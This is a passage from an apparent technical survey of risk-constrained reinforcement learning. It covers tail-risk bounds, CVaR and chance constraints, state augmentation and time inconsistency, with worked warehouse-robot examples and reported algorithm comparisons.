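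Kumar M, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, study problems with limits on both mean costs and exponential moments. They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets the limits, but they know of no way to compute it exactly. Their approximation ignores costs after step $T$ and tightens the limits to allow for them. For the robot, costs after step 1,000 add at most 0.004 to $C$, so at $\theta = 0.1$ the exponential limit needs to be only 0.04% tighter. Under a mild condition, the resulting policy meets the original limits and comes as close to the optimum as desired when $T$ is large enough.

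### Entropic value-at-risk

The Chernoff bound holds for every $\theta$ at which the designer knows the exponential moment, so the designer can use the $\theta$ that gives the lowest threshold for a given probability. *Entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, is that threshold:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \inf_{\theta > 0}\;\Big\{\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(C) + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\theta}\Big\} .$$

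EVaR is coherent and never lower than CVaR at the same $\varepsilon$. A limit on EVaR therefore implies the same limit on CVaR, which implies the chance constraint.

The steady policy has an EVaR of 1 at every $\varepsilon$. The gambling policy has an EVaR of 77 but a CVaR of 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and both are 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. An EVaR limit therefore discourages disasters even when their probability is below $\varepsilon$, but it may also rule out policies whose average cost over the worst episodes would be acceptable.

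### Assuming a shape for the tail

The tail bound is much smaller if the designer assumes a particular distribution for $C$, such as a Gaussian. Under a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, a cost of 21 is ten standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a cost at least that high is about $10^{-23}$. For the same mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0099, and the policy that costs either 0.8 or 21 attains this bound.

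A Gaussian fit can be accurate at one tail level and badly wrong at another. For the gambling policy, the Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a CVaR of 21.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, close to the true value of 20. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its CVaR is 27.5, but the true value is 100. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* found that a Gaussian fit understated the violation probabilities of trained policies by up to six orders of magnitude.

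The usual argument for a Gaussian is the central limit theorem, which concerns sums of many small random contributions. Sayedana and colleagues prove a version for undiscounted rewards as the horizon grows, provided new uncertainty keeps arriving. The gambling policy fails this condition because it has no new uncertainty after its first step. They give no such limit for a fixed discount factor, under which late steps contribute almost nothing however long the episode lasts. Even where the theorem applies, it describes typical totals and gives little information about very rare ones.

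The *generalised Pareto distribution* is a more cautious choice, because it is a model of the tail alone. Let $q$ be the VaR at $\varepsilon$. The assumption is that, among the episodes that cost more than $q$, the excess $Y = C - q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(Y > y) = \Big(1 + \frac{\nu y}{s}\Big)^{-1/\nu} ,$$

where $s$ sets the scale and the shape parameter $\nu$ sets how slowly the tail falls. At $\nu = 0$ the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/s}$.

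Keswani and colleagues use this assumption to sharpen what a CVaR limit implies. For $0 \le \nu < 1$ the mean excess is $s/(1-\nu)$, so the CVaR is $q + s/(1-\nu)$. If the CVaR is at most $\ell$, then $\ell$ is at least $s/(1-\nu)$ above $q$, and substituting this into the formula for the tail gives

$$\mathbb{P}(C > \ell) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1-\nu)^{1/\nu} .$$

They write the first factor as $1-\varepsilon$ because $\varepsilon$ is the confidence level in their theorem. The bound is $0.37\varepsilon$ for an exponential tail and $0.25\varepsilon$ at $\nu = 0.5$. Without the assumption, a CVaR limit guarantees only a bound of $\varepsilon$.

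A heavier tail gives a smaller bound because, for the same mean excess, it makes moderately large costs less likely and enormous ones more likely. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the VaR is 5 and the CVaR is 10. The probability of exceeding 10 is 0.0037 for the exponential tail and 0.0025 for $\nu = 0.5$. But the probability of exceeding 50 is about one in a million for the exponential tail and one in ten thousand for $\nu = 0.5$. A designer therefore needs to know $\nu$ to estimate the probability of extreme costs.

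The assumption fails when bad episodes all cost about the same. A policy that costs 10.1 in 0.99% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a CVaR just below 10 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Its cost exceeds 10 in 0.99% of episodes, well above the 0.37% that the theorem allows. The generalised Pareto distribution with $\nu \ge 0$ is also unbounded, so it can only approximate a discounted return with bounded per-step costs.

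SL-SAC, the algorithm that Keswani and colleagues propose, uses a neural network to learn the quantiles of the cost return and estimates the CVaR of an action from them, rather than fitting a Pareto tail. The penalty on that CVaR increases when the average cost of the worst recent episodes is too high. Several other networks estimate the reward and are trained with random noise to keep them from converging to poor solutions.

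SL-SAC had a lower mean cost than five other learners in seven of ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. These included all six speed-limit tasks but only one of the four navigation tasks. Mean costs do not test the theorem about the tail. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1, every method settled at a mean cost above the limit. CVaR is never below the mean, so it also exceeded the limit, and the theorem did not apply.

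### When the variance is infinite

A discounted return always has finite variance if the cost per step is bounded, but its variance can be infinite when costs have no upper limit, as with financial losses or the number of people a failure harms. For example, a generalised Pareto tail with $\nu$ between 0.5 and 1 has a finite mean but infinite variance. Cantelli's inequality then gives no useful bound, entropic risk and EVaR are infinite for every parameter, and no finite $b$ limits the surprise per step.

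Markov's inequality and the bound $d/\varepsilon$ on the CVaR still hold. Suppose $C$ exceeds $\ell$ with probability $(3\ell)^{-1.5}$ for every $\ell$ above $1/3$, which gives a mean of 1. The true probability of exceeding 100 is 0.0002, and Markov's bound is 0.01. A designer who knows a moment between the first and second can get a somewhat tighter bound. The mean of $C^{1.25}$ is about 1.5 here, so the probability of exceeding 100 is at most $1.5/100^{1.25}$, or about 0.005.

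Capping the recorded cost of each step would make the variance finite, but only for the recorded costs. If $\nu$ is 1 or more, even the mean is infinite, so no policy with such a tail can satisfy an expected-cost limit.

The table applies each bound to the gambling policy. $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function.

| What the designer knows or assumes | Bound or estimate for $\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell)$ | Gambling policy at $\ell = 100$ | Where it fails |
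|---|---|---|---|
| Mean $\mu$, costs never negative | $\mu/\ell$ | 0.01 | Returns can be negative without a floor |
| Mean and variance | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2)$ | 0.01 | Infinite variance |
| Surprise at step $t$ at most $\gamma^t b$ | $\exp(-(\ell-\mu)^2(1-\gamma^2)/(2b^2))$ | 0.99 | Permanent failures |
| Entropic risk at most $m$ | $e^{-\theta(\ell-m)}$ | 0.01 at $\theta = 0.1$ | Tails that fall like a power of the cost |
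| Gaussian distribution | $1-\Phi((\ell-\mu)/\sigma)$ | about $10^{-23}$ | Rare, large single losses |
| Generalised Pareto tail, CVaR at most $\ell$ | $\varepsilon(1-\nu)^{1/\nu}$ | at most 0.004 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Bad episodes that all cost about the same |

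## How can a limit on tail risk be imposed directly?

A designer can also cap the violation probability or the CVaR directly, which requires no assumption about the variance or shape of the cost distribution. Neither quantity is a sum of per-step terms, but adding the cost accumulated so far to the state turns the tail limit into an expected-cost limit on a larger problem. That problem can be too large to solve exactly, and a learner has to estimate the tail from the few episodes that reach it.

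### CVaR as a limit on expected overshoot

Write $F(\eta)$ for the expression that the CVaR formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev minimizes over the threshold $\eta$:

$$F(\eta) = \eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big] .$$

Take the gambling policy at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. For any $\eta$ between 0 and 100, only the falls exceed the threshold, so

$$F(\eta) = \eta + 20 \times 0.01 \times (100-\eta) = 20 + 0.8\,\eta .$$

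This is smallest at $\eta = 0$, where it equals 20. Below zero, every episode exceeds the threshold and $F(\eta) = 20 - 19\eta$, which is more than 20. The best threshold is always the VaR, which is 0 here.

The formula is useful because, once $\eta$ is fixed, a CVaR limit of $\ell$ becomes a cap on a mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(\ell-\eta) .$$

A badly chosen threshold can make the limit too strict but not unsafe, because $F(\eta)$ is never below the CVaR. With $\ell = 20$, the gambling policy passes at $\eta = 0$ but fails at $\eta = 10$, where its expected overshoot of 0.9 exceeds the cap of 0.5. A designer can therefore search for the policy and the threshold together.

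### Why the best action depends on the cost already spent

Near the end of a shift, the robot can make one more delivery through a crowded aisle, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 4. It has already accumulated a cost of either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and the limit allows the total cost to exceed 10 in at most 1% of shifts. This example ignores discounting.

A robot that has accumulated a cost of 2 can deliver safely, while one that has accumulated 8 would end at 12 if it delivered. A policy based only on the location and the load must treat both cases alike, so it can deliver in only 2% of shifts, for an average reward of 0.02. A policy that also uses the cost so far always delivers after a cost of 2 and delivers 2% of the time after a cost of 8, for an average reward of 0.51. Under a cap on the mean, knowing the cost so far would not help, because the delivery adds 4 to the total in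 either case.

Kim and Jang (2026) prove in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* that the tail probability of a cumulative cost does not decompose across stages. A two-stage example in which each stage costs 0 or 6 with equal probability makes this plausible. The total exceeds 10 with probability 1/4 if the stages are independent, 1/2 if their costs always match and 0 if they always differ, although each stage has the same cost distribution in all three cases.

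Their own solution is to draw up a finite list of candidate strategies, such as maintenance schedules, instead of building a policy step by step. They estimate the distribution of each strategy's total cost and pick the strategy with the best outcome among those that satisfy the chance constraint. In one of their comparisons, every strategy's mean cost was within the budget, but several strategies had more than a 20% chance of exceeding it. The method works with any cost distribution, but it cannot find a strategy that is not on the list.

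### Adding the spent cost to the state

The general remedy is *state augmentation*. Let $b_t$ be the allowance that remains before step $t$, starting from $b_0 = \eta$ and updated by

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma} .$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ converts the allowance into the units of the next step. If the robot starts with an allowance of 10 and incurs a cost of 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the remaining 9 units cover a cost of 9.09 one step later. When the episode ends after $T$ steps, $b_T = (\eta - C)/\gamma^T$. A final penalty of $\max(-b_T, 0)$, discounted by $\gamma^T$, therefore equals the overshoot $\max(C-\eta,0)$.

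When the state includes the allowance, the expected overshoot is therefore an ordinary expected discounted cost, and the linear program and the Lagrange multiplier can be used as before. For a chance constraint, the allowance starts at $\ell$, and there is an undiscounted final charge of 1 if the allowance has become negative. Chow and colleagues use both versions.

*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) uses augmentation to minimize the CVaR of a discounted cost. The optimal policy can be deterministic and depend only on the time, the state and the discounted cost so far. *A Convex Analytic Approach to Risk-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2015) formulates a chance-constrained problem as a linear program over occupation measures.

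Chow and colleagues also cite the deterministic result for problems with a CVaR limit, but such a limit can make randomization necessary. In the three-plan example, a robot that chooses only between the wide aisles and the ramp can meet a CVaR limit of 1 by taking the ramp at random in one shift out of 40. If it could not randomize, it could never take the ramp and still meet the limit.

Tossing a coin between two actions is often enough to get the best reward under a limit on violation probability. Each action available in a state has a violation probability and a reward, which can be plotted as a point in a plane. Randomizing among the actions reaches any point in the polygon that these points span, and the best reward for a given violation probability lies on an edge, between two corners. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision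 Processes*, prove that some optimal policy chooses between two actions in every state by tossing a biased coin, where both the bias and the two actions depend on the state. They also adapt CPO to train such policies.

### How large the problem becomes

With whole-number costs and no discounting, augmentation adds relatively few states. To check whether a total exceeds 10, the record needs only the values 0 to 10 and one more for "over the limit", so the number of states grows twelvefold. Discounting makes the record much larger. If each of 20 steps costs 0 or 1, there are 21 possible undiscounted totals, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ there are more than a million discounted ones, because every sequence of costs has its own total. In practice, the designer has to round. Rounding costs up keeps the guarantee but reduces the reward somewhat.

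No known method avoids this growth in general. Xu and Mannor (2011) proved in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* that the chance-constrained problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known ones. They also gave an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the costs, so it is practical when the costs are small whole numbers.

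The problem is hard even when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose that in each shift a robot passes a row of shelves and may collect an item from each, with a known reward and a known cost, while the total cost must stay within $\ell$. Maximizing the reward is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. It remains hard if violations are allowed in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of shifts, because the best policy then collects everything in a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of shifts and the best permitted set in the rest, and the designer still has to find that set. The problem is easy if the limit applies only to the mean cost. The best policy then collects items in decreasing order of reward per unit of cost until it reaches the limit, and randomizes whether to collect the last one.

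### A recursion that underestimates the CVaR

Another popular approach keeps a risk level in the state instead of the cost spent so far. It splits the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes among the possible next states and computes a CVaR for each share. This is correct for a fixed policy, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail when the recursion also chooses the policy, no matter how finely the designer divides the risk levels.

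To see why, suppose a coin toss sends the robot to aisle A, at a cost of 5, or to aisle B, where it has two options. The safe option costs 8, and the risky one costs 0 or 12 with equal probability. The aim is to minimize the CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which is the mean cost over the worst half of shifts. With the safe option, the worst half is all the shifts in aisle B, and the CVaR is 8. With the risky option, the worst half is the shifts that cost 12 and an equal number that cost 5, and the CVaR is 8.5. Randomizing between the options does not lower the CVaR below 8, so 8 is the minimum.

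The recursion selects the best option separately for each share $a$ of the visits to aisle B that could belong to the worst half. The safe option is best below $a = 0.75$, and the risky one is best above it. The worst-case share is $a = 0.75$, where the worst visits to aisle B average 8 under either option, which gives $0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 5 = 7.25$. No policy attains this value, because the robot has to choose an option before anyone knows which episodes turn out worst.

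The error can also change the robot's decisions. Suppose the robot could avoid the coin toss by taking a route that always costs 7.5. Using the recursion, it would reject that route because the coin toss appears to have a CVaR of 7.25, and it would end up with a CVaR of at least 8. Augmenting the state with spent cost avoids this error because it fixes the threshold $\eta$ first and then solves an ordinary expected-cost problem.

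### Learning a policy under a CVaR limit

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner can estimate the overshoot from sample episodes. The policy-gradient method of Chow and colleagues adjusts the threshold $\eta$, the policy parameters, and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ together. They state it for a cost objective. With a reward objective, each iteration runs as follows.

1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy and record the reward and the cost return of each.
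2. Compare the fraction of episodes in which $C \ge \eta$ with $\varepsilon$. If the fraction is larger, raise $\eta$, and if it is smaller, lower it. This moves the threshold towards the VaR.
3. Score each episode by its reward minus $(\lambda/\varepsilon)\max(C-\eta,0)$. Change the policy so that the actions taken in high-scoring episodes become more likely.
4. Estimate $F(\eta)$ from the same episodes. Raise $\lambda$ if the estimate is above $\ell$ and lower it otherwise, but never below 0.

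When the gambling policy runs for 1,000 episodes with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\ell = 10$ and $\eta = 10$, about ten episodes end in a fall. That is 1% of episodes, which is below the 5% set by $\varepsilon$, so the threshold $\eta$ goes down. The cost of each fall exceeds $\eta$ by 90 and brings a penalty of $1{,}800\lambda$, while the other 990 episodes receive no penalty. The estimate of $F(\eta)$ is $10 + 20 \times 0.01 \times 90 = 28$, which is above the limit $\ell$, so $\lambda$ goes up.

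The three updates use different step sizes, so that the threshold moves fastest and stays close to the VaR of the current policy, while the multiplier moves slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy if episode length is bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit. A better policy may still exist, and the theorem does not cover the policies used during training. For a chance constraint, the method drops the threshold and counts the episodes whose cost exceeds $\ell$.

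They also developed *actor-critic* versions, which learn an estimate of future cost and use the augmented state. In one test, a buyer has up to 20 steps to accept a price, which doubles with probability 0.65 at each step and halves otherwise. The limit was 3 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the table gives results over 10,000 episodes.

| Learner | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
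| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |

Both CVaR-limited learners met the limit, with CVaR well below it. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima and note that mixing in the unconstrained policy could use the remaining room under the limit to lower the mean cost. The actor-critic learner's mean cost was 21% above the unconstrained one, compared with 70% for policy gradient. Access to the accumulated cost may explain part of this difference, though the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

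The chance-constrained actor-critic kept its VaR below 3, as required, but its CVaR was higher than with no limit. Its mean cost was also higher than the CVaR-limited learner's, even though its constraint was looser.

In a second test, the learners chose advertisements over 15 steps in a simulator trained on data from a company's website. The worst 5% of visitors had to average at least 0.12 discounted clicks. Policy gradient raised that average from 0.037 to 0.126, while the mean over all visitors fell from 0.396 to 0.287. With actor-critic, the average for the worst 5% rose from 0 to 0.137, and the overall mean fell by more than half, from 0.581 to 0.253.

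### Measuring risk over steps instead of episodes

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) avoids augmentation by applying the risk measure to the reward of single steps, weighted by the discounted visit frequencies $x(s,a)$. In terms of cost, a CVaR limit then applies to the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps instead of the worst fraction of episodes. An *optimized certainty equivalent* generalizes the formula for $F(\eta)$ by allowing other penalties on $C-\eta$ in place of the overshoot term. CVaR is one member of the family, and an exponential penalty gives the entropic risk.

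For a fixed threshold, this is an ordinary constrained problem with a modified reward, so the designer can use an existing algorithm such as PPO to train the policy and adjust the thresholds and multipliers in an outer loop. Lee and colleagues prove that for each fixed threshold there is no duality gap if some policy stays strictly within the limits. The whole problem also has no duality gap if such a policy exists for all thresholds in a region around the best ones. They contrast this with the method of Chow and colleagues, which has no such result connecting its Lagrangian to the original problem.

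A limit on the worst steps does guarantee something about episodes. The worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes contains a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discounted steps, and these cannot cost more on average than the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of all steps. Hence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\text{cost of a step}) .$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the right-hand side equals the CVaR for both the steady policy (1) and the gambling policy (20). But it is also 20 for the robot that brushes a shelf independently with probability 0.01 at each step, although the variance bound shows that this robot's CVaR is at most 4.1. The right-hand side depends only on visit frequencies, so it cannot reflect how costs average out over a long episode.

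When each step costs either 0 or 1, the CVaR of a step is the average step cost divided by $\varepsilon$, up to a maximum of 1. For any $\ell$ below the largest possible return, the right-hand side is at most $\ell$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}[C] \le \varepsilon\ell$. For such costs, the risk-averse constraint is therefore the same as the crude rule from Markov's inequality, and it penalizes routine costs just as much.

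### Comparing the whole distribution with a safe one

*SteinGate* replaces the estimate of the tail with a comparison. The designer specifies a reference distribution $p$ of acceptable costs, and the algorithm measures how far the costs of recent episodes, with distribution $q$, deviate from it. For a function $h$ that gives high values to high costs, the certificate has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_q[h(C)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_p[h(C)] + B\,D(q,p) ,$$

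where $D$ is the *Stein discrepancy*, which the algorithm can compute from samples of $q$ and the slope of the log-density of $p$, and $B$ depends on $h$ and $p$. While the bound stays within the risk budget, the learner improves the reward. When the bound exceeds the budget, the learner ignores the reward and only reduces cost.

The algorithm first divides each cost by the limit and clips the result at 1. Many episodes then have a value of exactly 0 or 1, so the reference has separate probabilities for these two values and a smooth density in between. After clipping, a cost just above the limit counts the same as one ten times as high, so the certificate bounds how often violations happen but not how severe they are.

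The discrepancy also grows when costs differ from the reference in harmless ways. With a limit of 10, the steady robot's clipped cost is 0.1 in every episode. This matches any smooth density poorly, even though the robot never comes near the limit. By design, *SteinGate* treats this mismatch as a failure to meet the specification. In tests on continuous-control tasks, the method reduced the frequency and severity of violations during training, and its returns were competitive with those of other methods.

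### Limiting the mean and variance together

Cantelli's inequality leads to a tail limit that needs only two moments. Canary, the algorithm in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, requires the mean $\mu$ to be at most $\ell$ and

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\,\sigma^2 \;\le\; (\ell-\mu)^2 .$$

This condition requires Cantelli's bound to be at most $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the factor is 49, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. Any policy that satisfies this condition also satisfies the CVaR limit at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\ell$, and therefore the chance constraint.

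To work with the variance, Canary needs $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$ as a sum over steps. If $y_t$ is the discounted cost accumulated before step $t$, then

$$C^2 = \sum_t \gamma^t\big(\gamma^t c_t^2 + 2\,y_t c_t\big) .$$

For example, undiscounted costs of 1 and then 2 contribute 1 and $4 + 2 \times 1 \times 2 = 8$, which add up to 9, the square of the total cost of 3. Once the state includes $y_t$ and $\gamma^t$, the mean square is an ordinary expected cost.

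The policy update follows CPO. If any small changes to the policy satisfy both constraints, Canary picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If small changes can satisfy only the limit on the mean cost, Canary reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint. If they cannot satisfy the limit on the mean either, Canary reduces the mean cost. As in CPO, the bound on how far one update can break the constraints grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. The experiments use undiscounted costs, which correspond to a discount factor of 1.

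### How many episodes carry information

The main argument for Canary is statistical. If a policy exceeds the limit with probability $p$, the observed fraction of violations in $N$ episodes has variance $p(1-p)/N$. Dividing by $p^2$ gives a *relative variance* of about $1/(pN)$. With 1,000 episodes, the typical error is 32% of the true value at $p = 0.01$ and 100% at $p = 0.001$.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that, under certain assumptions, the relative variance is proportional to $1/(pN)$ for a constraint on the violation indicator, $1/(\varepsilon N)$ for a CVaR constraint and $1/(fN)$ for the Cantelli constraint, where $f$ is the probability that an episode has any cost. Each denominator is the expected number of episodes that contribute to the estimate. The same rates hold for the gradients used to update the policy. If every episode has some cost, shrinking $\varepsilon$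 does not make the Cantelli estimate less accurate. Measurements on one test task showed this pattern.

The result does not help with the gambling policy, for which $f$ and $p$ are both 0.01. It can also fail when every episode has a cost. For example, suppose a robot has a routine cost of 1 but falls in one shift in a thousand, for a cost of 100. Then $f = 1$, but falls account for 91% of $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$. The relative variance of the estimated mean square is $826/N$, not much lower than the $999/N$ for the fraction of violations. The proof excludes such cases by assuming a fixed limit on how unevenly the cost is spread among the episodes that have any. The advantage therefore holds for costs that vary moderately around a typical level, such as energy use, but not for rare disasters.

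### Canary against other tail limits

The experiments set $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and trained each method 30 times on three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a target among hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. A training run counts as safe if its average violation probability over the second half of training is at most 2%.

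CPO ran on an indicator cost, which is 1 if the total cost exceeds $\ell$ and 0 otherwise, with a cap of 0.02. This limited the probability of exceeding $\ell$ rather than the mean cost, so the comparison does not test an ordinary expected-cost limit. CPPO limits the CVaR with a Lagrange multiplier, and CVaR-CPO limits it with the type of update CPO uses.

| Task and method | Violation probability | Safe runs | Reward |
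|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt: Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt: CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt: CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt: CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal: Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal: CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal: CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal: CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake: Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake: CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
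| IcyLake: CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake: CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had the same share of safe runs as Canary and a higher average reward, but rewards varied too much between runs to establish a difference in reward. PPO without a limit violated the threshold in 69%, 51% and 31% of episodes on the three tasks.

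A learner that met a CVaR limit of $\ell$ would have a violation probability of at most 2%, so the high violation rates of CPPO and CVaR-CPO come from training that failed to meet the limit. Canary also ended every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal in violation of its own Cantelli constraint. The median distance between the mean and the threshold was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, instead of the required seven. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality only guarantees violation probabilities of at most 2.6% and 3.8%, so it does not explain the low violation rates measured on these two tasks.

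At the same distances, a Gaussian fit predicts violation probabilities of roughly $10^{-9}$ for EcoAnt and $10^{-7}$ for PointGoal. The observed rates were about two million times higher for EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher for PointGoal. They were much closer to the Cantelli bounds, at about a thirteenth of the bound for EcoAnt and between a quarter and a third of the bound for PointGoal.

### The price in reward

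The three warehouse plans can be compared exactly. The wide aisles give a reward of 0 at no cost, the narrow aisle gives a reward of 0.4 at a cost of 1, and the ramp gives a reward of 1 with a 2% chance of a cost of 100. The target is that the cost exceeds 10 in at most 2% of shifts.

| Limit | Best policy | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability at most 0.02 | Ramp in every shift | 1 | 2% |
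| CVaR at most 10 | Ramp in 9.1% of shifts, otherwise narrow aisle | 0.455 | 0.18% |
| Cantelli constraint | Ramp in 0.84% of shifts, otherwise narrow aisle | 0.405 | 0.017% |
| Mean at most 0.2 | Ramp in 10% of shifts, otherwise wide aisles | 0.1 | 0.2% |

All four limits guarantee the target. The cap on the mean gives the lowest reward, yet allows more falls than the CVaR and Cantelli limits. It counts the harmless narrow aisle so heavily against the allowance that the robot uses its whole allowance on the ramp. The chance constraint gives the highest reward because it does not depend on how large the cost of a fall is, so whether it is the right choice depends on whether the designer accepts a fall in one shift in fifty.

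The best reward that a policy can earn at a violation probability of exactly 2% is unknown in the experiments. On EcoAnt, CPO earned 203 at a violation probability of 3.0%, which suggests that Canary's 81 is well below what the chance constraint allows. Part of such a shortfall in reward comes from Cantelli's inequality, which must hold even for the worst distribution with a given mean and variance, and incomplete optimization can add to it. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs ended with slack in the Cantelli constraint, so the policies could probably have earned more even under that strict limit.

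## Does a guarantee made at the start still hold later in the episode?

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over everything that can happen after the start, so the expected cost from a later state can exceed it. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to aisle A, where it has no cost, or to aisle B, where its policy has a mean cost of 2. Ignoring discounting, the mean at the start is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which meets the cap of $d = 1$. But in half of all shifts, the robot goes to aisle B, where its expected cost is twice the cap.

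This is an example of *time inconsistency*, in which a policy that passes a test at the start fails the same test later, even though the robot has followed it exactly.

### Why constrained optima break Bellman's principle

In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches (*Bellman's principle of optimality*). Haviv showed in 1996 that this principle can fail when there is a cap on an average. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces his example. The system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, averaged over all outcomes. With probability 0.5, it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. Otherwise, it reaches a state $y$ with two actions. Action $a$ earns 10 per step, and action $b$ earns 20 per step but leads to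 bad states 10% of the time.

Considered from $y$ alone, $b$ is the better action, and its 10% is within the cap. Considered from the start, $b$ would bring the overall average to $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 15\%$, which exceeds the cap, so the policy must choose $a$. Chong and colleagues show that $a$ is still optimal at $y$ if the cap there is tightened to 5%, the amount left after allowing for the other region. They concede that this may not satisfy Haviv. The other region still rules out $b$, even though the system can no longer enter that region once it is at $y$.

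The remaining cap can also become too loose, especially in states that the policy rarely visits. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which a person wins a lottery with probability 0.1 and then decides whether to squander or save. The overall probability of bankruptcy must be at most 0.3.

| Outcome and choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
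|---|---|---|
| Win, squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win, save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose, squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose, save | 10 | 0.2 |

Without randomization, the best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. The overall probability of bankruptcy is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, but every winner goes bankrupt. If randomization is allowed, winners save, and losers squander with probability 0.64. Losers then have a 33% chance of bankruptcy, which is a much smaller breach.

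Solving the problem again at every step with the full cap is not a safe remedy. Suppose the robot's best plan is always to push past an obstacle now, at a cost of 1, and to avoid all cost afterwards. Each plan meets the cap, but a robot that replans this way at every step incurs a cost of 1 every time, and its cost return is 100.

### How often does the outlook become bad?

The cap does limit how often an episode takes a bad turn. The forecast $M_t$, which adds the cost paid so far to the discounted expected cost to come, is a martingale, and it is never negative if costs are never negative. *Ville's inequality* then gives

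$$\mathbb{P}\big(M_t \ge \ell \text{ for some } t\big) \;\le\; \frac{d}{\ell} .$$

To prove this, we freeze the forecast the first time it reaches $\ell$. Freezing does not change its mean, which is at most $d$. The frozen forecast is at least $\ell$ in every episode where the original reached $\ell$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of such an episode is at most $d/\ell$.

The bound is the same as Markov's, but it covers more episodes. The forecast exceeds $\ell$ at some point in every episode whose total cost exceeds $\ell$, and it can also reach $\ell$ in episodes whose total cost ends up lower. With $d = 1$, the forecast reaches 10 in at most 10% of shifts. In the coin-toss example, it reaches 2 exactly half the time, so the bound is tight.

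The same argument works for a chance constraint, because the probability of a violation, given everything that has happened so far, is also a martingale. If this probability starts at 1%, it rises to 50% or more in at most 2% of episodes.

However, the forecast measures all costs in units of step 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a future cost of 100 seen from step 500 adds only $0.99^{500} \times 100 = 0.66$ to it, so the forecast can stay below the cap even when a permanent fall is certain. In terms of the expected cost $V(s_t)$ as seen from step $t$, Ville's inequality becomes

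$$\mathbb{P}\big(V(s_t) \ge v \text{ for some } t \le T\big) \;\le\; \frac{d\,\gamma^{-T}}{v} .$$

For $v = 100$ and $d = 1$, the bound is 2.7% at $T = 100$ and 20% at $T = 300$. From $T = 459$ onwards it exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Without discounting, it would be 1% at every $T$.

### Giving each state its own limit

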